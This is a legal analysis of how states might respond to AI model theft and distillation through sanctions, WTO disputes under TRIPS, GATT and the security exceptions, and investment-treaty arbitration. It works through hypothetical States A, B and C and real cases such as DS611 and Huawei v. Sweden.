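Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) makes the best argument for sanctions. Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and risk little, and American companies cannot change that by closing accounts. If sanctions are discretionary, the President can offer to withhold them in return for the developers stopping and making verifiable commitments, an offer that automatic sanctions would rule out. The article also predicts that the House bill's reports would improve the public record, because the files behind existing listings are "legally durable but can be publicly opaque".

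The bargaining argument holds only if the threat of sanctions is believable. More than seven months after the White House memo, and after officials openly threatened sanctions over K3, no developer appears to have been sanctioned. Discretion also makes a listing hard to interpret. If Commerce lists Moonshot the week after trade talks collapse, other governments will reasonably suspect that the collapse prompted the listing, even if the evidence was good all along.

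Sanctions also have drawbacks for the state that imposes them. Just Security acknowledges that an Entity List designation would burden American cloud providers with screening, and that blocking orders would raise hard questions for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models. It also cites research suggesting that other Chinese laboratories acquire extracted abilities from published models and techniques. Sanctions on the laboratory that first extracted those abilities do not easily reach the others.

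The lack of a neutral judge is a more serious objection here than in many sanctions cases, because much of the evidence comes from the accused firm's competitor. State A could answer part of this objection without creating an international tribunal by appointing an independent examiner to check the developer's logs and adopting the EU's standard for reviewing sanctions listings, which is stricter than the American one. In the second *Kadi* judgment (2013), the EU's highest court required at least one of the reasons for a listing to have a sufficiently solid factual basis, and it expected judges to examine that basis themselves, including any confidential material.

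State A could also send the firm an unclassified summary and allow it 30 days to reply. Advance notice is risky before a blocking order, because the firm could move its money, and somewhat risky before an export ban, because it could stockpile chips. Neither risk applies to a list that only names distillers. Hearing from the firm before publishing such a list delays publication by a month, but it is the easiest way for a government to find out that it has the wrong firm.

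## Bringing the dispute to the World Trade Organization

Neither state can refuse to appear before the WTO. State A can complain that State B failed to protect the secrets in Model T, and State B can complain that State A's ban on Model S restricts trade. State B's claim is probably easier to make, because the ban is a published act of government, while State A has to show that State B's legal system failed. The losing state may still be able to stop the ruling from becoming binding.

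### State A's claim that its secrets went unprotected

State A would rely on TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. Article 39, which appears in the WTO's *Article 31bis* extract from the agreement, requires members to give companies a way to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their information dishonestly. The information must meet three conditions:

- *It is secret.* People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and cannot readily get it, at least in its exact arrangement.
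- *It has commercial value because it is secret.*
- *Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.*

T's weights met all three conditions when the employee smuggled them out. Under a footnote to the article, dishonest practices include breach of contract, breach of confidence, and acquiring information from someone who committed either, if the buyer knew or was grossly negligent in not knowing. The firm in State B therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that somebody else smuggled the weights. The footnote also helps State A a little with distillation, since breaking T's terms of service is a breach of contract, but State A would still have to show that T's answers were secret.

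Article 39 protects information only "so long as" it meets the conditions. Once the firm publishes S, most of the secret is gone, so State A should build its case on what happened before publication. Article 50 requires State B's courts to have the power to order prompt provisional measures, without first hearing the other side if delay is likely to cause irreparable harm. State A has a strong claim if T's developer learned of the theft in time and found that no court in State B could stop the publication. State A also has a strong claim if those courts cannot order the firm to produce specified training records, because Article 43 requires that power once the developer has presented the evidence reasonably available to it.

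State B's obligations under the agreement are weaker in other respects. Article 41 does not require members to divide their resources between intellectual property and other law enforcement in any particular way, so State A can't complain merely that State B assigned too few investigators. TRIPS requires criminal penalties only for deliberate trademark counterfeiting and copyright piracy on a commercial scale, so State B need not prosecute the theft of a trade secret. Its courts also need not be able to issue injunctions against people who acquired protected material before they had reason to know of the infringement, a group that would include many of the companies that host S.

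### Proving a policy that nobody wrote down

The WTO hears complaints about governments' "measures", which do not include a private firm's training run. Laws, court decisions and failures to act can all be measures if they are attributable to the state. State A could, for example, challenge a particular court ruling or a statute that denies protection to foreign owners. It is more likely to have a vaguer suspicion that State B's authorities ignore accusations that a domestic AI developer has copied a foreign model.

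The best guide to proving such a policy is *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (DS611), a complaint by the European Union. Chinese courts had forbidden owners of telecommunications patents to pursue cases in other countries while a Chinese court was setting the royalty. These orders, called anti-suit injunctions, came with daily fines for disobedience. The EU challenged five of them and also an unwritten policy behind them. In the award that the WTO (2025) circulated in July 2025, three arbitrators confirmed that the policy existed. The EU had to establish three things:

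- *Attribution*, which China did not contest.
- *Precise content*. The EU pointed to similarities between the five orders and to official bodies that had held some of them up as examples. It also had statements from the Supreme People's Court and the national legislature's standing committee encouraging more of the same.
- *General and future application*. The policy created expectations among courts and companies, affected an open-ended number of them and was likely to continue.

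China objected that the policy added nothing to the written laws and judgments the EU had cited as evidence of it. The arbitrators answered that the evidence showed more than several courts reasoning alike by coincidence, because the orders served objectives the government had expressed. They acknowledged that the burden of proving an unwritten measure is high.

State A would therefore need a series of cases in which courts or regulators turned away foreign developers for similar reasons, and official documents that praised or requested those results. One refusal to investigate would not be enough. State A should begin with a written request for information under Article 63.3 of TRIPS, which requires members to be ready to supply their laws and generally applicable decisions. The EU also won on this point, because China had not been prepared to answer one of the EU's questions.

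The United States could not prove such a policy against China on the public record. China's January policy package encourages distillation in manufacturing but contains no instruction to ignore trade secrets. American developers have lobbied instead of suing, so there is no series of failed cases in Chinese courts to cite. Anthropic would help a future American complaint more by bringing one well-prepared case in a Chinese court, even if it lost, than by lobbying.

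### Secrets held in another country

T's developer keeps its secrets in State A and may have no business in State B. The DS611 award also matters here because it changed what TRIPS requires members to do about one another's intellectual property systems. The original panel had held that each member need only put the agreement into effect at home. The arbitrators reversed this, reasoning that national systems cannot work if members may frustrate one another's. They found that China's policy breached the patent provisions of TRIPS because it kept patent owners from using rights they held abroad.

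This gives State A two arguments that it would hardly have had before 2025. If a court in State B fined T's developer for suing in State A, the facts would closely resemble those of DS611. State A could also argue that State B frustrates its protection of trade secrets when State B's intelligence service recruits an employee to steal T's weights. This second argument is weak because China's injunctions stopped owners from going to court, whereas a theft leaves State A's courts free to act against anyone they can reach. Article 39 also gives owners only the "possibility of preventing" misuse, which is less than the exclusive rights that a patent confers.

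It is unclear how far later panels will follow the award. The first question raised in *Thoughts on the WTO Arbitration Panel's Award* (2025), an early analysis on the law blog Comparative Patent Remedies, was the award's value as precedent. Another blog, Conflict of Laws, predicts that the award will affect cross-border copyright and trademark cases but does not list trade secrets. The arbitrators agreed with China that TRIPS creates no supranational system for enforcing private rights across borders. A state that merely does little about a model built on its territory is probably not frustrating another state's system in the arbitrators' sense.

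A related case may settle some of this. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) reports that the WTO established a panel on March 19, 2026 to hear the EU's complaint about Chinese courts setting worldwide royalties without both parties' consent (DS632).

### State B's claim against a ban

Suppose State A bans S. The obligations State B can invoke depend on whether a model is a good, a service or neither. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about how to classify digital products delivered over a network.

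| What State A bans | Likely classification | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops and robots with S installed | Goods | GATT: no import bans; no worse treatment than similar domestic goods; no discrimination between foreign countries |
| Access to S through an API | A service | GATS: no discrimination between foreign countries; market access and equal treatment only in sectors that State A has opened |
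| Downloads of S's weights | Unsettled | Possibly GATT, possibly GATS, possibly neither |
| Exports of chips to the firm that made S | Goods | GATT: no export bans; no discrimination between destinations |

The argument for treating downloaded weights as goods is that the same file on a disk would arrive as part of a good, and the means of delivery should not change the rules. The weights could instead count as a service because nothing tangible crosses the border, but S is free, and the firm that made it has no customers among the people who download it. The company that most clearly supplies a service is the one hosting the file, and it may not be from State B. State B should therefore claim under both the goods and the services agreements, in the alternative. WTO judges have accepted that both can apply to different aspects of one measure.

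If State A opened its computer services to foreign suppliers in the 1990s, it can't easily argue that its commitment excludes AI because it didn't have AI in mind. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, read China's commitment on distributing sound recordings to include distribution over the internet. In 2005 it held that a US ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had promised to open. The United States also promised to allow cross-border supply of computer services without limits, except for airline reservation systems, so a US ban on K3's API would be open to a serious claim if running a model counts as one of those services.

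For goods, a rule on internal sales breaches GATT if it treats imported products worse than similar domestic ones. State A will argue that a stolen model is not similar to one developed lawfully. This argument is weak because panels compare what products are, what they are used for and how buyers see them, and usually give little weight to how they were made. State A would have a stronger case if it banned every unlicensed derivative of a listed model, whoever built it. The proposed US model theft act exempts Americans, so a sales ban based on its list would be hard to defend as equal treatment.

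### Defending the ban as a response to theft

Before invoking national security, State A can argue that it is enforcing its own law. GATT allows measures necessary to secure compliance with GATT-consistent laws, including those on intellectual property and deceptive practices. GATS has a similar clause that also covers fraud. State A must show that a less restrictive measure would not be enough. In 1989 a GATT panel examined Section 337, the American procedure for excluding goods made with stolen secrets. It found that the procedure treated imports worse than ordinary US courts treated domestic goods, and that enforcement needs did not justify all the differences. A ban that follows a fair hearing and also covers domestic copies would be much more likely to be upheld.

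GATT also allows measures necessary to protect public morals. The United States relied on this exception to defend tax credits that paid a bonus for using American steel and components. It argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy partly through cyber-theft and the misappropriation of trade secrets. *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* (Zhou, 2026) explains why a WTO panel ruled against the United States on January 30, 2026. The panel found, and China accepted, that American rules against theft can reflect a public moral, but it concluded that the credits were not designed to protect that moral. Their text referred to economic and security aims, and a bonus for buying American steel did not convey disapproval of theft.

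The ruling helps the case for a ban on smuggled weights much more than the case for a ban on distilled models. A law that forbids dealing in stolen models and states its reason is plainly designed to express disapproval of theft. To defend a ban on distilled models, State A would have to show that its own law treats distillation as theft. The panel declined to extend the American moral against unfair competition beyond what US statutes regulated, and it counted US industrial policy as evidence against such a moral. If the United States banned K3 but took no action against xAI for distilling OpenAI's models, China would make the same argument about that inaction.

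Punitive tariffs would be no safer. Zhou notes that in 2020 another panel ruled against the tariffs the United States imposed on Chinese goods over China's treatment of American technology, and rejected the same public morals defence.

### The security exceptions, clause by clause

State A's other defence is national security. GATT Article XXI, GATS Article XIV bis and TRIPS Article 73 contain almost identical exceptions, and *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) prints them side by side.

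| Clause | What it permits | Use in a dispute over Model S |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Information | Withholding information if the state considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | State A could protect its intelligence sources, but might then be unable to prove its point |
| (b) Nuclear materials | Action the state considers necessary for its essential security interests, relating to fissionable materials | None |
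| (b) Military supply | The same, relating to arms traffic and to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment; in GATS, services that provision one | Could cover a chip ban on a developer that serves State B's army |
| (b) Emergencies | The same, taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations | State A's main defence for a general ban |
| (c) UN obligations | Action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security | Only if the Security Council requires sanctions |

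GATS adds that members must inform its council about measures they take under clauses (b) and (c), and about when they end them.

If State A restricts chips instead of the model, it may find the military-supply clause more useful than the emergency clause. Evidence that armed forces buy a developer's models is weak evidence of attribution, but it bears directly on whether chips sold to that developer indirectly supply a military establishment. The clause does not fit a ban on ordinary users downloading S.

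The central dispute about clause (b) concerns the words "which it considers necessary". They clearly leave some judgment to the acting state, but the United States maintains that they leave all of it, so that a panel can only record that a member has invoked the exception.

### What panels have been willing to review

The first panel to interpret the exception rejected the American view. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction, and the United States supported Russia as a third party. The panel held that a state decides for itself whether an action is necessary, but that a panel decides whether an emergency exists, because otherwise the listed circumstances would not limit the exception.

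The WTO panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to defence, military or public-order interests. A state may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them in more detail the further the situation is from war. The measure must also have a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won on these tests because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict with Ukraine and the restrictions concerned their shared border.

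The negotiating history supports the panel. The United States proposed the exception, and in 1947 its delegate warned against wording so broad that governments could adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". The present American position is a defensible reading of one phrase, but it makes the listed circumstances pointless. China told the panel that the panel had jurisdiction, though it urged "extreme caution", so China would find it hard to deny in a dispute over K3 that panels may review the use of the exception.

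In *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020), a panel applied the test under TRIPS. Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then carried the programmes of the Qatari company beIN, and Saudi measures effectively prevented beIN from hiring a Saudi lawyer to sue. The panel accepted that the complete break in relations, together with accusations of supporting terrorism, amounted to an emergency. It found that keeping Saudi lawyers away from a Qatari client was plausibly part of ending all contact with Qatar, but that refusing to prosecute the pirate was not, since prosecution would have required no contact with Qatar and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

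This case would weaken State B's defense if it invoked security to justify its failure to protect T's secrets. Even if the two states had broken off relations, State B would have to explain how it protected its territory or population by letting a private firm keep stolen weights.

The *US – Steel and Aluminium* cases (December 2022) are closer to a ban on S. The United States had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that global overproduction threatened industries its military needed. Panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye held that overproduction was not an emergency in international relations, which must be comparable to war in its effect on relations between states. Later that month, another panel ruled similarly on an American rule on marking goods from Hong Kong. It accepted that events in Hong Kong had strained relations but found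 no emergency, noting that trade and cooperation had largely continued. The United States appealed these rulings and still holds that each state may judge for itself whether the security exception applies.

### Would a ban on Model S survive?

State A will probably lose under these tests if it bans S solely because the firm copied T. The two states still trade and have embassies in each other's capitals, and the complaint concerns one company's loss to another. The dispute between Washington and Beijing looks similar. They have fundamental differences over technology and military power, but they have agreed a trade truce and their presidents have met since. Given that record, a panel would find it difficult to conclude that K3 created an emergency comparable to war.

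The answer could change if someone used S to attack State A's electricity grid and State B protected the attackers. State A could then describe its security interest precisely, and a ban on S in power stations and government networks would clearly relate to that interest. A ban on every use of S would be harder to explain if equally capable models from friendly countries stayed on sale. Any danger from S's capabilities is the same whether or not S descends from T, so a ban based only on descent would really protect T's developer. State A should therefore collect evidence of dangerous capability separately from evidence of derivation, and define the ban by capability if it intends to defend it on security grounds.

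### How long a case takes

A complaint begins with a request for consultations. If talks fail, the complainant can usually ask for a panel after 60 days. Under the WTO's rules, a decision should follow fairly quickly, but DS611 took almost three and a half years from the request for consultations to the award. Kanth's *In new twist, WTO overturns panel ruling in EU-China IP dispute* (2025) gives most of the dates.

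| Step | Time the rules envisage | What happened in DS611 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before a panel request | EU request on February 18, 2022; panel established January 27, 2023 |
| Choosing the panel | 20 days, after which either side can ask the WTO's director-general to appoint it | March 28, 2023 |
| Panel report to the parties | Normally 6 months from the panel's appointment | February 21, 2025, almost 23 months later |
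| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | April 22 to July 21, 2025, exactly 90 days |
| Compliance | A "reasonable period", normally no more than 15 months | China told the WTO that its top court withdrew the policy on September 23, 2025 |

Compliance was quick but not very visible. China IPR reports that ordinary searches of the court's websites in April 2026 did not turn up its notice, although publication had been one of the issues in the case.

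This timetable suits a dispute about a lasting policy much better than one about a particular model. A panel cannot order State B to keep S offline during the case, and both T and S will probably be obsolete by the time it reports. State A should therefore frame its complaint around how State B's courts will treat the next stolen model. The consultations may be more useful to State A than the judgment, since they oblige State B to discuss the dispute within weeks.

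### Appealing into the void

The loser of a panel case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers, and by December 2019 too few remained. WTO members can still file appeals. A panel report does not become binding until the appeal ends, so an appeal that nobody can hear suspends the report indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

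In the recent tax-credit case, for example, the panel recommended that the United States withdraw the credits by October 1, 2026. The United States appealed in February, so that deadline never became binding. China also cannot get the WTO's authorisation to retaliate on the basis of a suspended report. If China won a case over a ban on K3, the United States could do the same.

Some WTO members have agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear appeals. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, they promise to send appeals in disputes between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Brazil belong to it, and the United States does not. DS611 was the second appeal under the arrangement, according to ABS News Service's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China*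 (2025). China accepted a partial defeat in that case. Had it lost to a country outside the arrangement, such as the United States, it could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body.

Before it spends years on a claim, State A should check whether both states participate. If either doesn't, State A can propose a one-off agreement on appeals, which WTO rules permit, or a promise by both sides not to appeal. It should do this at the start, before either government knows who will lose.

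Reform seems unlikely to help soon. Zhou points to proposals from the United States in December 2025 and the EU in January 2026, and observes that members now question principles as basic as equal treatment of all trading partners. Zhou also describes a proposal from the trade scholar Joost Pauwelyn to give the WTO "less law and more politics", with more bargaining between the disputing governments. That might produce a settlement over a model like S, but neither state would get a ruling on where the model came from.

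No government appears to have filed a WTO complaint about an AI model. The closest case is DS615, in which China requested consultations in December 2022 over US controls on exports of advanced semiconductors. The United States answered that national security was not a suitable matter for WTO dispute settlement. China does not appear to have asked for a panel.

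## Investor claims against bans on allegedly derived models

If a foreign state bans Model S, the firm that made it can bring an arbitration claim against that state under an investment treaty, without State B's help. Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, count more than 2,500 such treaties. Compensation is still valuable to the firm after the model is obsolete.

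No known arbitral award concerns a ban on an AI model. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, and several governments have barred its app from official devices, but no treaty claim appears to have followed. *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* (Eftekhar 2026) considers such claims very likely. The closest precedents concern telecoms equipment, satellite spectrum and a chipmaker.

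China and the United States have no investment treaty, so Moonshot could bring a treaty claim against the United States only through a subsidiary in a country that has one. US agreements commonly let Washington refuse protection to a foreign-owned subsidiary that has no real business in that country. A more realistic respondent is a third state that follows a US listing with its own measures. Huawei, Hikvision and Wingtech were all on the US Entity List before Sweden, Canada and the Netherlands, respectively, acted against them, and all three companies have since brought or threatened treaty claims. These cases show that claims tend to arise against third states that act after a US listing, though they do not prove that those governments were following Washington.

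Suppose State C has an investment treaty with State B. State A lists the maker of S and shares intelligence with State C in confidence. A week later, State C bans S.

### Which treaties and which investors

The firm can arbitrate only the kinds of complaint that the treaty allows. Many treaties that China signed in the 1980s and 1990s let investors arbitrate only the amount of compensation due for an expropriation. UNCTAD's *China*, a list of cases kept by the UN's trade and development body, illustrates how inconsistently tribunals have read such clauses. A Chinese company that claimed $55 million over a cancelled traffic-management contract in Ghana lost on jurisdiction in 2023 under a 1989 treaty. But a British investor won $26 million from China in 2025 under a 1986 treaty with similar wording.

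A firm that can bring only expropriation claims would lose its most promising complaint, unfair treatment. It might get around this limit with a most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment as good as State C gives investors from any other country. The firm would argue that this treatment includes better arbitration terms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different* reports that the Swedish Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument on June 26, 2026, although tribunals remain divided.

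The firm must also qualify as an investor of State B. In *Huawei v. Sweden*, the most important pending case, Huawei owns its Swedish subsidiary through a Dutch company. Sweden argues that the treaty protects Chinese investors only if they hold their assets directly and Beijing authorised them to invest in 5G. According to *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, Huawei replies that the treaty covers "every kind of asset" and requires authorisation only to make "an investment".

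If the maker of S is not covered by a suitable investment treaty, it cannot safely restructure to gain coverage after the accusation. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when a dispute over plain cigarette packaging was already foreseeable, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim against Australia as an abuse of rights.

### Does the firm have an investment in State C?

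Investment treaties protect investments in the host state's territory. To decide whether something is an investment, tribunals usually look for a contribution of money or other assets, some duration and some risk. Under the ICSID Convention, which created the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes, many tribunals also ask whether it contributed to the host's economy. Whether there is a protected investment in S's case depends on how the firm does business in State C.

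*A local subsidiary with data centres* almost certainly qualifies. The firm owns shares, servers and contracts there, and it can lose money on all of them. State C may still argue that the firm never had a right to offer S in particular. Sweden similarly argues that Huawei had no right to a place in the new 5G networks. Huawei answers that the ban stopped it from performing contracts it had already signed and reduced the value of its subsidiary. The maker of S should therefore be able to show customer contracts that name S or clearly cover it.

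It is doubtful that a paid online service run from abroad counts as an investment in the host state. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian drug company had prepared its products in Canada to meet American rules. The tribunal considered this ordinary cross-border trade and found no investment in the United States. Other tribunals have accepted weaker connections to the host state. For the Swiss inspection company SGS, a small liaison office in the Philippines was enough, although the company did most of the work elsewhere. A French bank's loans to Dominican borrowers also counted, although the bank paid out the money from France.

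Eftekhar thinks a company may have an investment if a country makes it obtain a licence or install servers before it can sell subscriptions. That seems right, but the argument depends mostly on the licence and the servers. Lightfoot and colleagues warn that a tribunal may treat a company with no local presence as a trader rather than an investor. A three-year contract for computing capacity in State C would probably support the firm's claim more than having a hundred thousand subscribers there.

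*Free downloadable weights* are the weakest basis for a claim. The copies are on other people's computers, and the firm has committed nothing to State C and earns nothing there. The firm might own a registered trademark for the model's name, but that asset is probably not worth much. If its licence makes large companies pay, it may also have contracts with users in State C, though a tribunal could regard those as export sales.

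So the maker of an open model may be unable to challenge a ban, while a company that rents out the same model from local servers could. If that company's owners come from a third country that has a treaty with State C, they can sue over the loss of their business even though they did not make S.

### What the ban might breach

The firm's best argument is fair and equitable treatment, a standard that appears in almost 95% of investment treaties. It protects investors against arbitrary conduct, unfair procedure and broken assurances on which they reasonably relied. State C's ban is vulnerable on procedure because the firm had no warning, saw no evidence and had no chance to reply. Tribunals generally examine whether the process was fair more closely than whether the result was right, so State C could lose this claim even if S is a copy of T.

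The argument about broken assurances is weaker. Eftekhar suggests that investors who entered a country before it regulated AI may have expected the rules to stay light. But no developer could reasonably expect governments never to regulate AI, let alone to tolerate stolen weights. The firm would need a more specific assurance, such as a licence for S. Some treaties also guarantee only the minimum standard of treatment that customary law requires. US investors in the online retailer Coupang face that narrower standard in their dispute with South Korea over the government's response to a data breach.

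*National treatment* requires State C to treat the firm no worse than local companies in similar circumstances. The firm would look for a developer in State C that had also trained on T's answers but was allowed to keep its model on the market. *Most-favoured-nation treatment* extends the comparison to investors from other foreign countries. An American ally that banned Kimi K3 would have to explain why it left xAI's models on sale even though xAI has admitted distilling OpenAI's models. It could answer that Moonshot allegedly used false accounts, but it would need evidence of them.

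*Indirect expropriation* means destroying most of an investment's value without taking legal ownership. If the subsidiary can run other models on its servers, the firm has lost a product but still has a business, so an expropriation claim probably fails. The claim is much stronger if S was the subsidiary's only product and the ban is permanent. A ban of a few weeks while State C investigates would not normally count as expropriation.

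State C should also be careful how it asks for proof. Some recent trade agreements forbid governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of doing business, and Lightfoot and colleagues think this ban could cover compulsory access to an AI company's algorithm or model. State C would be safer asking the firm to show its training records to an independent examiner bound by confidentiality than demanding copies for a ministry.

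### Does the treaty protect a model built by unlawful extraction?

State C could argue that the treaty doesn't protect S at all because its maker acquired it unlawfully. It could rely on the legality requirement, under which a treaty protects only investments made in accordance with the host state's law. It could also invoke the broader "clean hands" doctrine, which would bar claimants from profiting from their own wrongdoing, regardless of whose law they broke.

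Fraud on the host state can defeat a claim. In *Inceysa v. El Salvador* (2006), a Spanish company had won a vehicle-inspection contract with false financial information, and the tribunal declined jurisdiction. In *Churchill Mining v. Indonesia* (2016), the investors relied on forged mining licences. The tribunal did not find that they had forged the documents, but it rejected their claims, partly because they had not looked into warning signs about their local partner. A developer that blames a reseller for false accounts should likewise expect to be asked what it checked.

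Neither case fits S well, because in both the deception secured the investment in the host state, whereas the extraction of T harmed a company in State A. The maker of S may have properly registered its subsidiary in State C, paid its taxes and opened its data centres before it trained S. Tribunals usually apply the legality requirement to how an investor made the investment, not to what it did later, so the subsidiary and data centres would probably keep their protection.

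State C's position improves if the firm lied to State C itself. In *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2008), an investor concealed who was really buying an oil refinery, and the tribunal denied it protection even though the treaty contained no express legality requirement. State C could therefore require every developer applying for a licence to declare which models it trained on and how it obtained access to them. If the maker of S signed a false declaration, State C would have a legality defence based on its own law.

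Clean hands is a less reliable defence. The tribunal in the *Yukos* cases against Russia (2014) refused to recognise clean hands as a general principle that bars claims, but reduced the damages by 25% because Yukos's tax abuses had contributed to the loss. A tribunal seems more likely to treat S similarly than to dismiss the claim outright.

Under either doctrine, the tribunal would have to consider where S came from. If State C alleges that S was built from copied weights, it would have to prove that S descends from T and, in practice, that the firm knew this or ignored signs of it. If it alleges distillation, proof that the firm used false accounts might be enough to raise the objection, but State C would still have to link those accounts to S for the objection to affect an investment in S.

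The tribunal would probably hear this objection together with the rest of the case. In *Huawei v. Sweden*, the tribunal refused to decide Sweden's jurisdictional objections first. It considered whether an objection is serious, whether the tribunal can decide it without examining the merits, and whether it would end or substantially narrow the case. The allegation that S is stolen is serious, but it overlaps heavily with the reasons for the ban. State C also takes a risk by raising it, because if it fails to prove the theft, it will also have failed to justify the ban before the tribunal.

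### The security defence in decided and pending cases

State C will probably say that it banned S to protect national security. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* surveys cases in which governments have used that defence, with mixed results.

| Dispute | What the state did | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Devas v. India* | Had a state company cancel a lease of satellite spectrum | India liable, but security reasons justified 60% of the cancellation |
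| *Deutsche Telekom v. India* | The same cancellation | India liable; security defence rejected |
| *Global Telecom v. Canada* | Stopped an Egyptian investor from taking voting control of a mobile operator | Claims rejected in 2020 |
| *Huawei v. Sweden* | Excluded Huawei's equipment from 5G networks | Pending |
| Wingtech and the Netherlands | Intervened in Wingtech's Dutch chipmaker, Nexperia, in September 2025 | Notice of dispute |
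| Hikvision and Canada | Ordered the camera maker to close its Canadian business in June 2025 | Court challenge and threatened treaty claim |

The two Indian cases arose from the same decision but came under different treaties. The Devas shareholders claimed under India's treaty with Mauritius, which allowed action "directed to" protecting essential security. Deutsche Telekom claimed under the treaty with Germany, which allowed only restrictions "necessary" for that purpose. The looser wording in the Mauritius treaty reduced India's liability but did not eliminate it. The tribunals awarded about $111 million to the Devas shareholders and $93 million to Deutsche Telekom, before interest.

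Canada won *Global Telecom* because the tribunal deferred to its security assessment when applying the ordinary standard of fair treatment. A state can evidently win without relying on a security clause, and having one does not guarantee a win. *Security Threats and Diminishing Market Access* (Faulks, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing Huawei's claim against Sweden with a hypothetical one against Germany. Faulks expects tribunals to focus on how abruptly the state acted, whether the remaining business is viable and whether the response was proportionate to the threat. Even without a security clause, the state can argue that reasonable regulation in the public interest requires no compensation. Freshfields' *State power and the reshaping of investor-state arbitration* notes that lawyers still disagree about whether this argument covers security restrictions.

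Faulks's conclusion holds for clauses that let the tribunal assess a state's security claim, but other clauses prevent it from doing so. Under the US trade agreement with Colombia, if a state invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies", and in 2024 a tribunal rejected American investors' claims on that basis. The US agreement with South Korea has the same language, which weakens the case of Coupang's investors. Canada's treaty with China excludes some decisions under Canada's investment-screening law from arbitration, so Hikvision could lose without a tribunal considering whether its cameras were dangerous. Freshfields reports that new treaties increasingly let the state judge its own security needs. How much good faith a tribunal can still demand under those clauses will depend on their wording, as it does under the WTO's exceptions.

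*Huawei v. Sweden* should eventually clarify how investor claims fare under treaties without a security exception, since the treaty between China and Sweden has none. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei's equipment from new 5G networks and ordered companies to remove equipment already installed by January 1, 2025. The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban* quotes the Stockholm judge as saying that only the security police and the military "have a full picture" of the threats. Huawei objected that nobody had shown it had done anything wrong. It claims 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million. The tribunal heard the case in London from November 25 to December 5, 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) scheduled the last written submissions for June 2025. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending in July 2026, and no award appears to have followed.

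Sweden's defence may not work as well for a ban on S. Sweden was predicting what Huawei or the Chinese government might do, and courts are reluctant to second-guess predictions about security. Whether S descends from T, however, is a question about the past that examiners can investigate. As at the WTO, State C would find it easier to defend a ban based on what S can do than one based on its origin.

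### What the tribunal would ask State C

State C based its ban on evidence that belongs to State A. The tribunal can order State C to produce documents, but it has no power over State A or T's developer, and State C may have promised to keep the intelligence secret. How far a tribunal may rely on secret evidence is a problem for the law of proof. State C should at least expect requests for:

- *its own file from before the ban*, showing what its officials received, whether they questioned it and whether they considered a narrower measure;
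- *the evidence on origin*, including any lineage test and the account logs;
- *its treatment of other models*, especially local ones that face similar accusations;
- *its dealings with the firm*, including any licence, warning or chance to respond.

If State C's file contains only a summary from State A and a draft press release, State C will find it very hard to show that it made a reasoned decision. State A could ask to make its own submission. In April 2024, the European Commission applied to take part in Huawei's case, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2024).

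The firm would have to disclose documents too. In ICSID's *Procedural Order No 4* (2023), the tribunal ordered Huawei to produce full versions of contracts it had submitted in redacted form, though it let the company withhold people's contact details and, for the time being, purchase orders. The maker of S should expect similar orders for its customer contracts in State C and, if State C raises the legality defence, for its training data and records of how it obtained access to T. If disclosing those records would seriously harm the firm, it should weigh that harm before suing.

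### What State C might have to pay

A tribunal would compensate the firm for its losses in State C, not for sales it lost elsewhere because other countries copied the ban. Suppose the subsidiary was worth $80 million the day before the ban and is still worth $45 million afterwards because its data centres can run other models, a loss of $35 million. If the tribunal attributed 60% of the ban to genuine security concerns, as in *Devas*, the award would fall to $14 million. If it instead reduced the damages by a quarter for the firm's own misconduct, as in *Yukos*, State C would owe $26.25 million.

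The origin of S could matter again when the tribunal values the claim. If T's developer could have persuaded a court in State C to stop the use of S within months, the firm should not recover years of expected profit from it. The short commercial life of AI models also limits the claim. A Chinese investor that claimed $1.078 billion from Nigeria won $55.7 million in 2021, so the large figures in notices of dispute, such as the $8 billion threatened over Nexperia, are a poor guide to what a state will eventually pay.

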